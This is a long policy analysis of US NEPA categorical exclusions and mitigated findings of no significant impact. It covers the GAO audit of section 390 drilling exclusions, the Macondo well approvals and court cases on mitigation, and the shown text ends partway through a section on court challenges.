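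Some classes of action no longer get any NEPA review. In an interim rule of July 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) turned one of its lists of exclusions into a list of administrative and routine actions that need no NEPA review, not even a check for extraordinary circumstances. Scarlett approves of removing a class from review where an agency concludes that it no longer counts as a major federal action. Most of these actions are probably routine office work, but a fall in the number of exclusions could mean that agencies had moved classes further from scrutiny.

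### How many there are

In April 2026, more than 80 agencies had over 2,000 categorical exclusions between them, according to Scarlett, who takes the figure from the Categorical Exclusion Explorer, CEQ's searchable database. The Congressional Research Service reports that by July 2025, CEQ estimated that exclusions made up over 95% of all NEPA reviews. GAO reported an estimate of about 95% in 2014.

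The Clean Air Task Force figures from 2026 give more detail on energy reviews, mostly since 2000. Exclusions made up 96% of 19,370 reviews at DOE and 87% of 11,375 at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land for the Interior Department. These two agencies account for about 98% of the energy reviews in the sample, so the overall figure of 91% mostly reflects their reviews. Records from the Forest Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and some other agencies are too patchy to show whether they use exclusions as often. Many of the exclusions cover paperwork and research grants rather than construction.

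None of this shows a trend. In 2010 CEQ wrote that the number and scope of excluded activities had "expanded significantly" since the late 1970s, but it gave no count. Its 2020 rulemaking estimated that there were over 2,000 exclusions and that agencies used them about 100,000 times a year. "Over 2,000" in both 2020 and 2026 is compatible with no growth or with several hundred additions. There appears to be no published count by year. CEQ could produce one fairly easily by adding creation and revision dates to the Explorer. It would need the revision dates because an agency can widen an exclusion a great deal without adding to the total. The share of reviews that use exclusions can't show much growth either, because it has little room to rise from 95%.

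### Are exclusions now reviews in themselves?

Some reformers have the opposite concern, that exclusions take too much work to use. Green Tape's *Categorical Exclusions Aren't Enough* (2025), republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticizes policymakers for thinking that an exclusion takes a project out of NEPA. It argues that CEQ invented exclusions in 1978 because the law had already spread to nearly everything the government does, down to picnics and hiring. On this view, an exclusion is a way of complying with NEPA, and an agency still has to show that it complied. The article's wider complaint is that this has become so laborious that exclusions are now reviews in their own right.

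The legal part of this is not in dispute, but there is evidence that some exclusions take a lot of work. Training slides from the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) treat "substantial evidence" and the administrative record as topics that staff must master to use exclusions. The case studies include a gas pipeline relocation that involved a Native American tribe, a trail near historic sites, and a wildlife permit for a 500-megawatt solar project.

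Those cases also suggest that much of the work comes from federal laws other than NEPA. The solar permit concerned endangered species and the trail concerned historic resources, and CEQ noted in 2010 that documentation may be necessary to comply with the Endangered Species Act or the National Historic Preservation Act. An agency would still have to do that work if Congress repealed NEPA. Exempting these projects from NEPA would eliminate the paperwork that NEPA alone requires, which may be a small part of the total.

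The typical exclusion takes much less time and paperwork. The Clean Air Task Force says it takes days or weeks, compared with a median of 10 months for an environmental assessment of a low-carbon energy project and 33 months for an impact statement. Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026) reports that an exclusion can shorten permitting from several years to a few weeks, though only in the most extreme cases. Even *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, which argues for much less review, accepts that excluded actions proceed with minimal documentation. Ten of NIST's 18 draft exclusions would have needed no documentation. The "days or weeks" figure comes from a definition, though, and nobody seems to have timed a large sample of exclusions.

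The complaint is stronger when all uses are counted together. If agencies use exclusions 100,000 times a year and each use takes one working day, the work requires roughly 450 full-time staff. At a week each, it requires more than 2,000. Most of that effort goes to actions that would never have caused harm, and it is fair to ask whether an agency needs to fill out a form before hiring someone.

The complaint leaves out that, for larger actions, auditors need a written record to check a decision. DOE has had a policy of posting its documented determinations since 2009 and still used exclusions for 96% of its energy-related reviews, so publishing evidently hasn't made exclusions too burdensome to use. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* describes CE Works, a platform the council is testing to digitise the process of completing an exclusion.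 If agencies publish the completed forms, the platform could both cut paperwork and leave a better record.

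## Two exclusions for oil and gas drilling, and what reviews of them found

Outsiders rarely check how agencies use exclusions, but they have reviewed some for oil and gas drilling. GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) audits five exclusions for drilling on federal land. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) traces the approvals for BP's Macondo well, the source of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

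### Five exclusions written by Congress

Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005 partly to speed up drilling. Before then, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had no exclusion in force for drilling permits, though it had used one before 1989. Section 390 of the Act created five exclusions:

1. Disturbing less than five acres of ground, if the total on the lease is no more than 150 acres and a site-specific NEPA study already exists.
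2. Drilling at a location or well pad where someone has drilled in the past five years.
3. Drilling in a developed field, if a land use plan or NEPA document from the past five years analysed such drilling as reasonably foreseeable.
4. Laying a pipeline in a right-of-way corridor that the agency approved in the past five years.
5. "Maintenance of a minor activity", other than construction or major renovation of a building or facility.

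Congress gave these activities "a rebuttable presumption" that an exclusion applies, but did not define what would rebut it. BLM decided that only a failure to meet the listed conditions would. It told staff not to check for extraordinary circumstances, because the exclusions came from a statute rather than a regulation. Environmental groups thought that extraordinary circumstances, such as harm to an endangered species, should also rebut the presumption. BLM's reading gave the exclusions a broader reach, but staff still had to visit every proposed well site and comply with the laws on endangered species and historic sites.

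BLM used the third exclusion for more than 60% of the drilling permits it approved under section 390. The exclusion's weakness is that a land use plan is enough to support it, and BLM officials called such plans a "30,000-foot analysis". In the 2003 plan for its Farmington office in New Mexico, BLM stated that it had not assessed site-specific effects and would do so when companies applied for permits. The exclusion then let the office skip that assessment by citing the plan. Critics described this to GAO as a shell game. The practice was legal, so an audit that only counted violations would have missed it.

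### What the audit found

The auditors compared headquarters' figures for fiscal years 2006 to 2008 with records from the 30 field offices that handled oil and gas, 26 of which had used the exclusions. They also read a random sample of 215 decision documents from those 26, usually two to five for each kind of exclusion at each office. The sample covered all 26 offices but gave little information about the heaviest users. It included 25 of 638 decisions at the Buffalo office in Wyoming, but only five of 1,221 at Farmington. GAO therefore warned against using the sample to project an overall violation rate.

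BLM had used the exclusions for about 6,100 of its 22,000 drilling permits (28%) and for about 800 other approvals. Three offices accounted for two-thirds of those permits. The auditors counted 6,897 uses in all, but BLM headquarters had counted 5,748, missing about one in six. More than 800 of the 1,149 uses were missed because offices had approved several wells in one decision and counted that as a single use.

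The auditors found six kinds of violation of the law:

| Violation | Instances found | Field offices |
|---|---|---|
| Approving several wells in one decision, under an exclusion for a single well | 31 | 11 |
| Using a drilling exclusion for something other than an oil or gas well | 7 in the sample, over 140 more in office records | 11 |
| Starting work after the five-year limit | 3 | 3 |
| Treating a site with no earlier drilling as already drilled | 5 | 2 |
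| Using the maintenance exclusion for other work | 4 | 2 |
| Approving a well without the required NEPA document | 1 | 1 |

The auditors found breaches of BLM's own guidance more often, in 85% of the offices they sampled. In 95 cases, the decision lacked a required expiry date. At 17 offices, the documents contained too little information to show whether the exclusion applied. Another 21 breaches occurred because staff at three offices were too cautious and checked for extraordinary circumstances, although BLM had instructed them not to.

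Many of the errors were technical. One office approved eight wells on one pad in a single decision. Correcting that might have meant only giving each well its own file number, without changing the environmental work. An activity that staff approved under the wrong exclusion might have qualified for a different one. GAO found no deliberate evasion and blamed unclear guidance and a lack of oversight.

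Other errors may have defeated NEPA's purpose, which is to inform the agency and the public before a decision. A proposal for many wells might have needed an environmental assessment or a full impact statement. The most troubling case was not on the list of violations. An office began approving 18 more wells under the second exclusion almost two months before it signed an environmental assessment for the same location. Staff apparently knew about the 18 wells, but the assessment did not cover them. BLM officials said that fuller reviews would probably have led to the same approvals. GAO accepted this but thought that the wells' locations and conditions might have been different. It did not count the serious errors, so the audit cannot show how often significant effects were missed because an exclusion was used.

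Offices appear to have stretched the exclusions. By their own records, they used the two drilling exclusions for 146 of 810 non-drilling approvals, or nearly one in five. The sample included approvals for electrical lines and wells for storing water. Some of the errors probably spread by copying. In Bakersfield, California, staff would take a recent decision and replace the project details, and staff at some offices admitted that faulty templates may have compounded mistakes. Copying of this kind is a mundane way for one exemption to become a precedent for the next. The audit shows that offices read the exclusions loosely, but it covered only three years and did not track errors over time, so it does not show whether their readings became looser.

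The audit is also relevant to the argument that exemptions free staff to study riskier cases. BLM officials said a typical use saved a few hours of staff time. At four hours each, 6,900 uses would save about 27,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for 15 people. Many offices used the time to work on their backlog of drilling applications. Environmental inspections increased, but BLM had also hired about 200 people, and the auditors could not link the increase to the exclusions.

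Air quality provides the best hint that the skipped analysis mattered. Ozone had reached or exceeded allowable levels around the three BLM offices that used the exclusions most, in Pinedale, Wyoming; Farmington, New Mexico; and Vernal, Utah. The Environmental Protection Agency and others attributed this partly to wells that BLM had approved under section 390. A Pinedale official said that a normal review of closely spaced wells would have required an analysis of their combined effects, whereas the exclusions let the office approve them one at a time. However, offices that use a drilling exclusion heavily also tend to have a lot of drilling, and ozone might have risen just as much with full reviews. Outsiders would have struggled to investigate because Pinedale did not publish its uses of the exclusions, so people had to file freedom of information requests to identify them.

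### The attempted repair

Environmental and historic preservation groups had sued BLM over drilling near Nine Mile Canyon in Utah, where they feared truck dust would damage ancient rock art. BLM settled in March 2010 and agreed not to use section 390 where extraordinary circumstances were present. *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (Gaffigan 2011), testimony to Congress by a GAO director, describes the instruction memorandum that followed in May. It required staff to check for extraordinary circumstances, to rely only on NEPA studies specific to the drilling site, and to keep new wells within the range of effects BLM had already analysed. The memorandum would have closed the gap at Farmington.

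The memorandum lasted 15 months. An oil and gas trade association sued, and on 12 August 2011 a federal court in Wyoming ruled in *Western Energy Alliance v. Salazar* that the memorandum was a regulation that BLM had adopted without the proper procedure. The court blocked the memorandum nationwide but did not decide whether it was consistent with section 390 or what "rebuttable presumption" meant.

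In 2005, BLM had told its staff to skip the check, also through an internal memorandum. That instruction stood for more than four years, while the stricter one was struck down in its first reported challenge. One pair of memoranda is limited evidence, but it shows that procedural rules meant to restrain agencies can also make it harder for them to tighten a loose exemption.

BLM could have reissued the stricter rules as a formal regulation. GAO knew of no such step by November 2016 and closed all three of its recommendations (clearer guidance, standard forms and a plan for oversight) as not implemented. GAO had also suggested that Congress clarify section 390, but Congress had not done so by December 2016. There seems to have been no second audit to show whether the error rate fell as staff gained experience.

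Other changes have since reduced review of drilling. In 2018, BLM issued a memorandum to streamline NEPA review of wells that start on non-federal land and reach federal minerals, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. In October, the Department of the Interior added an exclusion of its own making to its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2026) for winter exploration in the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska, an area of about 23 million acres. The exclusion covers seismic surveys and drilling permits.

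### The exclusion behind the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded at Macondo, an exploratory well in almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, and about 4.1 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the Interior Department's offshore regulator, had approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion.

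MMS had done a good deal of environmental review before that point:

| Date | Decision | Review | Treatment of spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | National five-year leasing programme | Impact statement | Assumed a platform spill of about 1,500 barrels |
| April 2007 | Eleven lease sales in the Gulf | Impact statement | Modelled a spill of 4,600 barrels |
| October 2007 | The sale that included BP's lease | Environmental assessment | Found no new significant impact |
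| March and April 2009 | BP's exploration plan | Categorical exclusion | No new analysis |
| May 2009 to April 2010 | Four drilling permits | Categorical exclusion | No new analysis |

MMS approved the last two permits on the days BP applied for them, the final one five days before the explosion.

NEPA allows agencies to rely on a broader, earlier study, which is called tiering. But tiering depends on reviews becoming more specific as a project gets closer. Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a legal analysis for Congress, explains that courts had accepted limited study of spills at the leasing stage because regulators could look more closely before anyone drilled. At Macondo, the reviews became less detailed as drilling approached. Alexander adds that an exclusion is supposed to mean that an action has no significant effects, not that someone studied the effects earlier. BLM likewise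 put off detailed study in its Farmington plan, then cited the plan as a reason to skip that study.

The earlier studies were a poor substitute for a site-specific one. BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, so a single day of that spill would have been 35 times the size of the spill MMS had modelled. MMS staff compared BP's figure with its response plan, but the figure never appeared in the NEPA documents. MMS had also calculated a greater than 99% chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years, but had not modelled one. The 1979 Ixtoc I blowout had leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, but MMS left it out of its probability estimates because the well was in Mexican waters.

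The Council on Environmental Quality dates the exclusions to 1981 and 1986, but Alexander thinks the one for exploration plans goes back to 1978. Companies had drilled about 330 deepwater wells in the Gulf by 1986 and 3,754 by 2010.

The exclusion for exploration plans did not cover facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or those using "new or unusual technology". In 1986 that wording might well have kept Macondo out of the exclusion, but each new deepwater well makes deep water less untested. The exclusion could therefore widen without any change to its text, and without anyone studying what a deepwater blowout would do. This would be exemption creep, and the public would have no notice to object to. This is an inference from the wording, since the Council did not report how MMS staff interpreted "relatively untested deepwater" in 2009.

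Federal law also gave MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, far too short for a full impact statement. But the deadline doesn't fully explain why MMS used an exclusion, because the agency wrote environmental assessments for exploration plans in other waters, including the Arctic, under the same limit. The Council also noted that the regulator may have some discretion over when an application is complete and the 30 days begin. In 2010, House members proposed extending the limit to 90 days or removing it, but their bills did not become law.

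### What happened after the spill

The Council published its findings in August 2010. It did not judge whether any particular study was adequate, partly because of litigation over the spill. Its main criticism was that information got lost between stages of review. In a 2000 study of deepwater drilling, for example, MMS had discussed how hard a blowout would be to control and estimated that stopping one might take up to 120 days. The study called for more research and proposed evaluating measures to prevent and contain spills, but those measures did not appear in the later reviews or in the conditions of the lease sale. The Council made seven recommendations, including that the regulator analyse catastrophic spills even if unlikely, and reconsider its exclusions in light of the risks of deepwater drilling.

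On the same day, the Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited* (2010) restricted offshore exclusions to activities with limited environmental risk. Staff could not use them for deepwater drilling like Deepwater Horizon's, even after the temporary ban on such drilling ended. According to Alexander, the directive to staff barred the old exclusion for any plan involving a subsea blowout preventer, a device on the seabed for sealing a well in an emergency. This is a much better limit than "relatively untested deepwater" because it depends on a piece of equipment and won't loosen as the industry gains experience.

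Interior also promised a comprehensive review of the exclusions. It opened the review on 8 October 2010 and received 21 letters and 3,264 copies of a form letter. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) later took over this part of MMS's work. As of April 2024, its page on the review listed no outcome and still gave the exclusions from the 1980s as the existing ones. Interior may have finished the review without saying so there, but it evidently had not replaced the old list. Protection against a repeat therefore rested largely on a directive, which is weaker than a rewritten exclusion, as BLM's experience with its 2010 memorandum suggests. In April 2026, Interior began merging BOEM with the bureau responsible for offshore safety.

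### Would a fuller review have prevented the blowout?

An environmental study probably would not have prevented the blowout on its own. MMS could have approved the plan whatever the study found, and such a study does not include an engineering inspection of the well. If MMS had written an environmental assessment in 2009, it might have repeated the spill size estimates from 2007. Alexander notes that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis, although the regulations at the time did cover unlikely catastrophes where credible science supported the analysis. MMS had also read its own staff's account of blowout risk in 2000 and concluded that none of the missing research was urgent enough to delay decisions.

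A fuller review would have had a better chance of improving the response to the spill. BP stated in its exploration plan that it was equipped to handle a spill of 300,000 barrels a day. The well leaked at no more than about 62,000 barrels a day, yet roughly five-sixths of the oil ended up in the Gulf. If MMS had published an assessment that relied on BP's claim, other agencies and coastal states could have questioned it. Nobody can know whether they would have, or whether MMS would have listened.

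## Findings of no significant impact that rest on promised mitigation

The exclusion at Macondo depended only on the type of activity, so BP's assurance that it could handle a huge spill played no formal part in it. In a mitigated finding, the agency relies on such assurances to justify skipping the full study. During the shorter study, it changes the design or attaches conditions until it predicts that the remaining harm will be insignificant.

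Mitigation can mean avoiding harm (for example, by routing a road around a nesting site), limiting it, repairing it later, or compensating for it by protecting something similar elsewhere. Compensation requires the most trust, because the damage is certain and the agency can only predict that the benefit will offset it.

### Drilling among grizzly bears

In 1980 the mining company ASARCO asked the US Forest Service for permission to spend four years exploring for copper and silver in the Cabinet Mountains Wilderness in Montana. The dispute that followed reached the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, whose opinion in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982) gives the history in detail.

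ASARCO wanted to drill 36 holes at 22 sites in the first year and to continue at a similar pace afterwards. Together, the sites would take up only about half an acre of a 94,272-acre wilderness, but perhaps a dozen grizzly bears lived in the part where ASARCO would drill. Noise and activity from helicopters, crews and nearby logging could drive the bears away from their dens and feeding grounds.

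The Forest Service got from there to a finding of no significant impact in four steps:

1. Its staff concluded that the drilling, combined with other activity in the area, could harm the bears. They recommended 14 restrictions, including fixed helicopter corridors, a ban on overnight camping, daily removal of food scraps and an end to each season's work by 31 October.
2. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects endangered species, reviewed ASARCO's proposal and found it "likely to jeopardize the continued existence of the grizzly bear".
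3. The same agency then described a way to avoid this. ASARCO would have to stop a month earlier each year, and the Forest Service would have to close some roads and reschedule or cancel some of its own timber sales.
4. The Forest Service adopted all of these measures, found no significant impact and skipped the full study. Its approval covered exploration only, so a mine would need a comprehensive review of its own.

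This case reflects fairly well on mitigated findings. If everyone kept to the plan, the bears faced less disturbance in autumn and less traffic than they would have under ASARCO's original proposal. But the Forest Service was not the only judge of its mitigation. A second agency, with a legal duty to protect the bears and no stake in the drilling, had specified what was needed. An agency whose project threatens no protected species may have no such reviewer.

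### From a warning to conditional approval

The Sierra Club, Defenders of Wildlife and others sued, relying on advice that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had given agencies the year after the approval. The answer to question 40 in *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) was that an agency could count mitigation only if a statute or regulation imposed it, or if it was part of the original proposal. Agencies were not to use the possibility of mitigation "as an excuse to avoid the EIS requirement" (an EIS is an environmental impact statement). If staff thought of the measures during the shorter study, the agency should usually go on to prepare the full statement, so that the public and other agencies could comment on them.

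CEQ did accept some findings that relied on mitigation, such as one for a small hydroelectric dam whose developer had made a binding commitment from the start to build fish ladders, keep enough water flowing downstream and replace any lost wetlands. It also let an agency redefine a whole project, for example by moving an industrial park away from a wetland, as long as the public had 30 days to review the new version. CEQ mainly objected to remedies that an agency devised midway through the process and never submitted for public review.

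The D.C. Circuit found CEQ's advice unpersuasive because it was informal, had not gone through public notice and comment, and came about nine months after the Forest Service's decision. The court reasoned that NEPA requires a full study only when significant effects will occur, and that no significant effects will occur if the mitigation measures "completely compensate" for the harm.

That follows only if people carry out the measures and the measures work. The judges accepted that the measures would be carried out because the Forest Service could suspend or revoke ASARCO's permission. But that power covered only what ASARCO did. The Forest Service itself was responsible for the road closures and timber sales, and if it had reopened a road, revoking ASARCO's permission would have penalized the company for the agency's decision. The Endangered Species Act might have given the bears' defenders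 another way to sue, but the court did not discuss how anyone would hold the Forest Service to its part of the plan.

Four more federal appeals courts had accepted mitigated findings by 1992, according to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals in *O'Reilly v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2007). The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) promised new guidance in its annual report for 1987–88. A CEQ task force recommended it again in 2003, and CEQ issued it in January 2011 as *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011).

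Once it was settled that agencies could rely on mitigation, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) turned to the conditions for doing so. It approved of mitigated findings where the agency committed to the measures, had a way to ensure they were carried out, and kept the public informed. It also wanted measurable standards, so that an outsider could tell whether a measure had succeeded. The law firm Hobbs Straus reported in *Council on Environmental Quality Issues Guidance on Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011) that CEQ called monitoring "essential" when a finding depended on mitigation, but acknowledged that agencies had limited resources for it.

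### What remains in force

Very little of this survives as official policy. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) confirmed the removal of its regulations in January 2026 (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). It has also withdrawn the 1981 answers and the 2011 guidance, the latter on a web page still titled *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*. When CEQ withdrew a batch of guidance on 29 June 2026, it said it would review each document and might reissue or replace it, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026).

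The legal change is smaller than it looks, because neither document was ever binding. The 2023 amendments to NEPA still require agencies to set out the basis for a finding of no significant impact in a concise public document. The amendments put no conditions on the use of mitigation, so those conditions now come from three other sources.

The law firm Pillsbury reports that many agencies, including the Departments of Energy, Interior and War, have moved their procedures from detailed regulations towards guidance documents, which are easier to update. An agency that keeps its monitoring rules in a guidance document can generally loosen them without asking for public comment.

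Conditions that an agency writes into a permit under another law, such as the Clean Water Act, have the force of that permit. The December 2026 permitting law may have made them harder to enforce. In a memo of 30 October opposing the law while it was still a bill, David Bookbinder argued that it would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits and make it "virtually impossible" for the government to enforce them. Agencies and courts have not yet applied the law, but if he is right, a developer could break the promises behind a mitigated finding at little risk.

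Courts based their tests for these findings mostly on the general rule that an agency must have reasons and evidence for its decisions, and that rule still applies. They also relied partly on regulations that CEQ rescinded in 2025.

### What judges look for

A mitigated finding usually survives a lawsuit if the agency can show that the measures are likely to work and that someone can ensure they are carried out. An agency can meet the second requirement and still fail the first.

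*National Audubon Society v. Hoffman*, decided in 1997, concerned a Forest Service plan to cut timber around Lamb Brook in Vermont and to lengthen and improve a logging road into the area. People were already riding all-terrain vehicles there illegally, and one of the agency's own experts warned that more public access outside winter could harm black bears. To address this, the Forest Service planned to "obliterate" a stretch of the road near its existing end, hoping riders would think the road stopped there.

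The Forest Service did not know how many riders there were, had not studied whether the trick would fool them, and had no plan to check afterwards or try something else. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled that the finding of no significant impact was arbitrary. The court required "substantial evidence" that mitigation would work, so that agencies would not be tempted to propose measures just to avoid the full study.

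The court said that a programme to monitor the road closure and ensure that it worked would have been enough evidence. So an agency that doesn't know whether a measure will work can commit to checking instead. That seems reasonable if the agency must act when the measure fails. In an earlier Vermont case that the judges cited, the permit required monitoring of wetlands and contained a detailed fallback plan in case the first remedy failed. A bare promise to "monitor" would give much less assurance, because staff could watch the measure fail and do nothing.

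The plaintiffs also had an affidavit from a former Forest Service employee, who alleged that the agency had settled on its finding before finishing the assessment and had trained staff to tailor documents to a chosen result. Other employees replied that the former employee had misunderstood the training. The court found no strong showing of bad faith and excluded the affidavit. Testing the evidence for the mitigation itself had the advantage that the court could decide the case without knowing anyone's motives.

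*O'Reilly* concerned a housing development near Covington, Louisiana. The landowners first applied to fill wetlands for a three-phase project on 147 acres, then withdrew that application and applied for the first phase alone, which covered 82 acres, including 39.5 acres of wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers granted the permit in 2003 with a mitigated finding. The permit required the developer to protect a 100-foot buffer along a stream in perpetuity and pay for a conservation group to acquire and manage 47.5 acres of wetlands elsewhere. These conditions were binding, and the Corps would revoke the permit if the developer did not comply.

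The assessment never explained why these measures would be enough. It predicted "moderate to major" harm to wildlife habitat and said the buffer might shelter some species while others might disappear from the site. It relied on "Best Management Practices" to keep sediment out of the water but did not describe them. It asserted, with no data, that the project would have a minimal effect on flooding in storms up to the size that comes once in 25 years, and said that bigger ones could flood the houses. Over 30 years, there is roughly a 70% chance of at least one storm that large or larger. It is also not obvious that protecting 47.5 acres makes up for losing 39.5. If the protected land was already wetland, the region still ends up 39.5 acres short. The trial judge complained that the document listed harms and measures but that "nothing in the Document connects the two together".

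The Fifth Circuit agreed, and also faulted the Corps for ignoring combined effects, since the trial court had counted 72 other permits within three miles. It did not require a full study. The Corps no longer defended its finding on appeal and asked only for the chance to reconsider, perhaps with a second assessment and another mitigated finding, and the court amended the order that had prevented this. The Second Circuit had also returned the decision to the Forest Service. An agency that loses one of these cases can therefore try again with better reasons, whether or not it improves the mitigation.

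The Fifth Circuit later gave agencies a way to avoid the test in *Atchafalaya Basinkeeper v. U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs* (2018), a case about an oil pipeline through a Louisiana swamp. The Corps argued that *O'Reilly* applied only when an agency first found that a project's effects would be significant and then that mitigation would reduce them, whereas here it had considered the effects and the mitigation together. The majority upheld the finding. A dissenting judge objected that the court was creating different levels of scrutiny for findings that all relied on mitigation. The objection seems right, because an agency that admits how much harm the original project would do now faces a harder test than one that never works it out. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling, which told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases, probably weakens both tests.

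### Why mitigated findings may do some good

One argument for these findings is that they can lead to more mitigation than a full impact statement would. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency writing a full statement under NEPA must discuss mitigation but need not adopt any, so it can predict serious damage, publish the prediction and approve the project unchanged. An agency that wants to skip the statement must at least promise to reduce the damage. In *Cabinet Mountains*, the bears might have fared worse if the Forest Service had written the full statement.

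Bradley Karkkainen, whose work gave Selbst the idea of a graded threshold, gave the classic explanation for this in *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002). He describes the impact statement as a "penalty default", an outcome burdensome enough that people will change their behaviour to avoid it. By the Clean Air Task Force's medians for low-carbon energy projects, skipping the statement saves about 23 months. If a developer loses $100,000 for each month of waiting (an invented figure), that is worth $2.3 million, and any mitigation that costs less saves the developer money. The true saving is probably smaller, because the projects that get full studies tend to be more complicated.

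By accepting mitigated findings, the courts created an incentive that nobody designed into NEPA. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* describes this as encouraging mitigation in a "backhanded way" and contrasts it with California's environmental review law, which requires agencies to adopt feasible mitigation. California's requirement also covers the most harmful projects, whereas the federal incentive is strongest for projects near the threshold of significance. If no affordable change could make the harm insignificant, the federal incentive gives the developer no reason to offer any mitigation.

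Rawlins (2011), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, argues by contrast that mitigated findings of no significant impact (FONSIs) have multiplied, blurred the line between the short study and the long one, and weakened the protection that NEPA offers. One clear loss is the comparison of alternatives. CEQ advised in 1981 that a short assessment should generally run to 10 or 15 pages and discuss alternatives briefly. A full study of the Louisiana subdivision might have closely examined building only on the 42 acres that were not wetland.

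The two accounts can be reconciled. Karkkainen's abstract also reports critics' charge that mitigated findings violate the spirit of full disclosure, and his own main complaint is that NEPA requires no follow-up monitoring. The incentive that leads a developer to offer $2 million of mitigation also encourages it to deliver as little as it can get away with. Whether the bargain is good for the environment depends on how often developers and agencies keep their side of it.

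### Whether anyone keeps the promises

The evidence on whether promised mitigation is carried out is mostly the judgement of people who know the system. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) says that agencies and developers don't always carry out mitigation plans, that an agency may not monitor the results, and that the public may never see the results when it does. This is credible, but it gives no failure rate, and a rate of 5% would justify very different reforms from a rate of 50%. A rate is hard to get because monitoring isn't required, and without monitoring, as Karkkainen points out, the actual effects stay undisclosed.

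Even modest failure rates could push many of these projects over the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that developers carry out 80% of promised measures and that 80% of those work as predicted. A project that depends on one measure would then stay below the threshold 64% of the time, and a project that needs three independent measures would do so 26% of the time. Real projects may do better, since cautious staff often add more measures than they need, and a partial failure can still leave the harm small.

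An auditor could draw 100 mitigated findings at least five years old, visit the sites, and record whether anyone carried out each measure and whether it worked. This would be easier than auditing categorical exclusions, because the agency has already written down the harm it expected and the measures meant to prevent it. Monitoring during the project is better still if the agency decides in advance which results will force a change. In the Cabinet Mountains, for instance, a biologist's report of bears abandoning their dens could have stopped the helicopters automatically.

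The stakes are higher now that agencies also use mitigation to skip the short study. The 2026 guidance on exclusions lets an agency modify a project to avoid extraordinary circumstances, an approach Greenberg Traurig compares to the mitigated finding. But an exclusion may leave only a short form, or nothing, whereas the Corps had to publish its assessment of the Louisiana subdivision, and residents could read it and see that it made no sense. Past mitigated findings can also serve as evidence for new exclusions, whether or not anyone checked that the mitigation worked.

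When an agency finds that a project is low-risk because of its safeguards, it is making a claim about the project and predicting what people will do for years afterwards. It can be right about the project and still be wrong overall, so the finding's reliability depends on how well the safeguards are checked.

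## How courts and appeal boards have treated challenged exemptions

Because audits of exemptions are so rare, lawsuits have been the main outside check on them. In a NEPA case, a federal judge reads the file the agency had when it decided and asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Roughly, that means the agency ignored something important or reached a conclusion that its own evidence doesn't support. The judge doesn't decide whether the project will do harm. Opponents of a categorical exclusion can challenge its use for one project or the agency's decision to create it. If a court strikes down the exclusion itself, no later project can rely on it.

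### Attacking the exclusion itself

After severe wildfires in 2000 and 2002, the Forest Service wanted to clear brush and small trees faster. In 2003 it created an exclusion for thinning up to 1,000 acres and deliberately burning up to 4,500 acres per project. It based the exclusion on a review of more than 2,500 past projects, compared with the eight reviews behind the Department of Energy's reactor exclusion. The Sierra Club sued, and in *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of the western states, ruled against the agency.

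The Forest Service went wrong partly by deciding to create the exclusion before asking its offices for data to support it. It also hadn't assessed the combined effects of many such projects, and it had worded the exclusion too loosely to keep harmful projects out. The appeals court told the trial judge to block the exclusion until the agency had assessed it properly.

The Forest Service dropped the exclusion, but thinning without a study resumed under others. In 2014 and 2018 Congress created exclusions for forest projects of up to 3,000 acres, with conditions such as a collaborative planning process. The agency also had an older exclusion for "timber stand improvement", which has no acreage limit, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit let the agency use it for commercial thinning in California. The 2007 ruling ended one exclusion but probably had much less effect on how much thinning went ahead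 without a study.

Parts of *Bosworth* may also be out of date. The court relied on CEQ regulations that no longer exist and on a definition that required agencies to consider the combined effects of a class of actions, a requirement Congress left out in 2023. The objection to gathering evidence after the decision rests on a more general principle, so it has a better chance of surviving. Opponents of the reactor exclusion could raise it, since executive orders were pushing the Department of Energy towards new exclusions months before it published its record. They would have to show that the department had already made up its mind, which an order to move quickly doesn't prove.

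### Attacking one use of it

In September 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved the departure routes at Phoenix's main airport, partly to save fuel. The new routes sent jets over historic neighbourhoods that had been fairly quiet. The FAA had used an exclusion because its modelling predicted noise would not rise enough to count as significant. Over the next two weeks the airport received more noise complaints than in the whole previous year.

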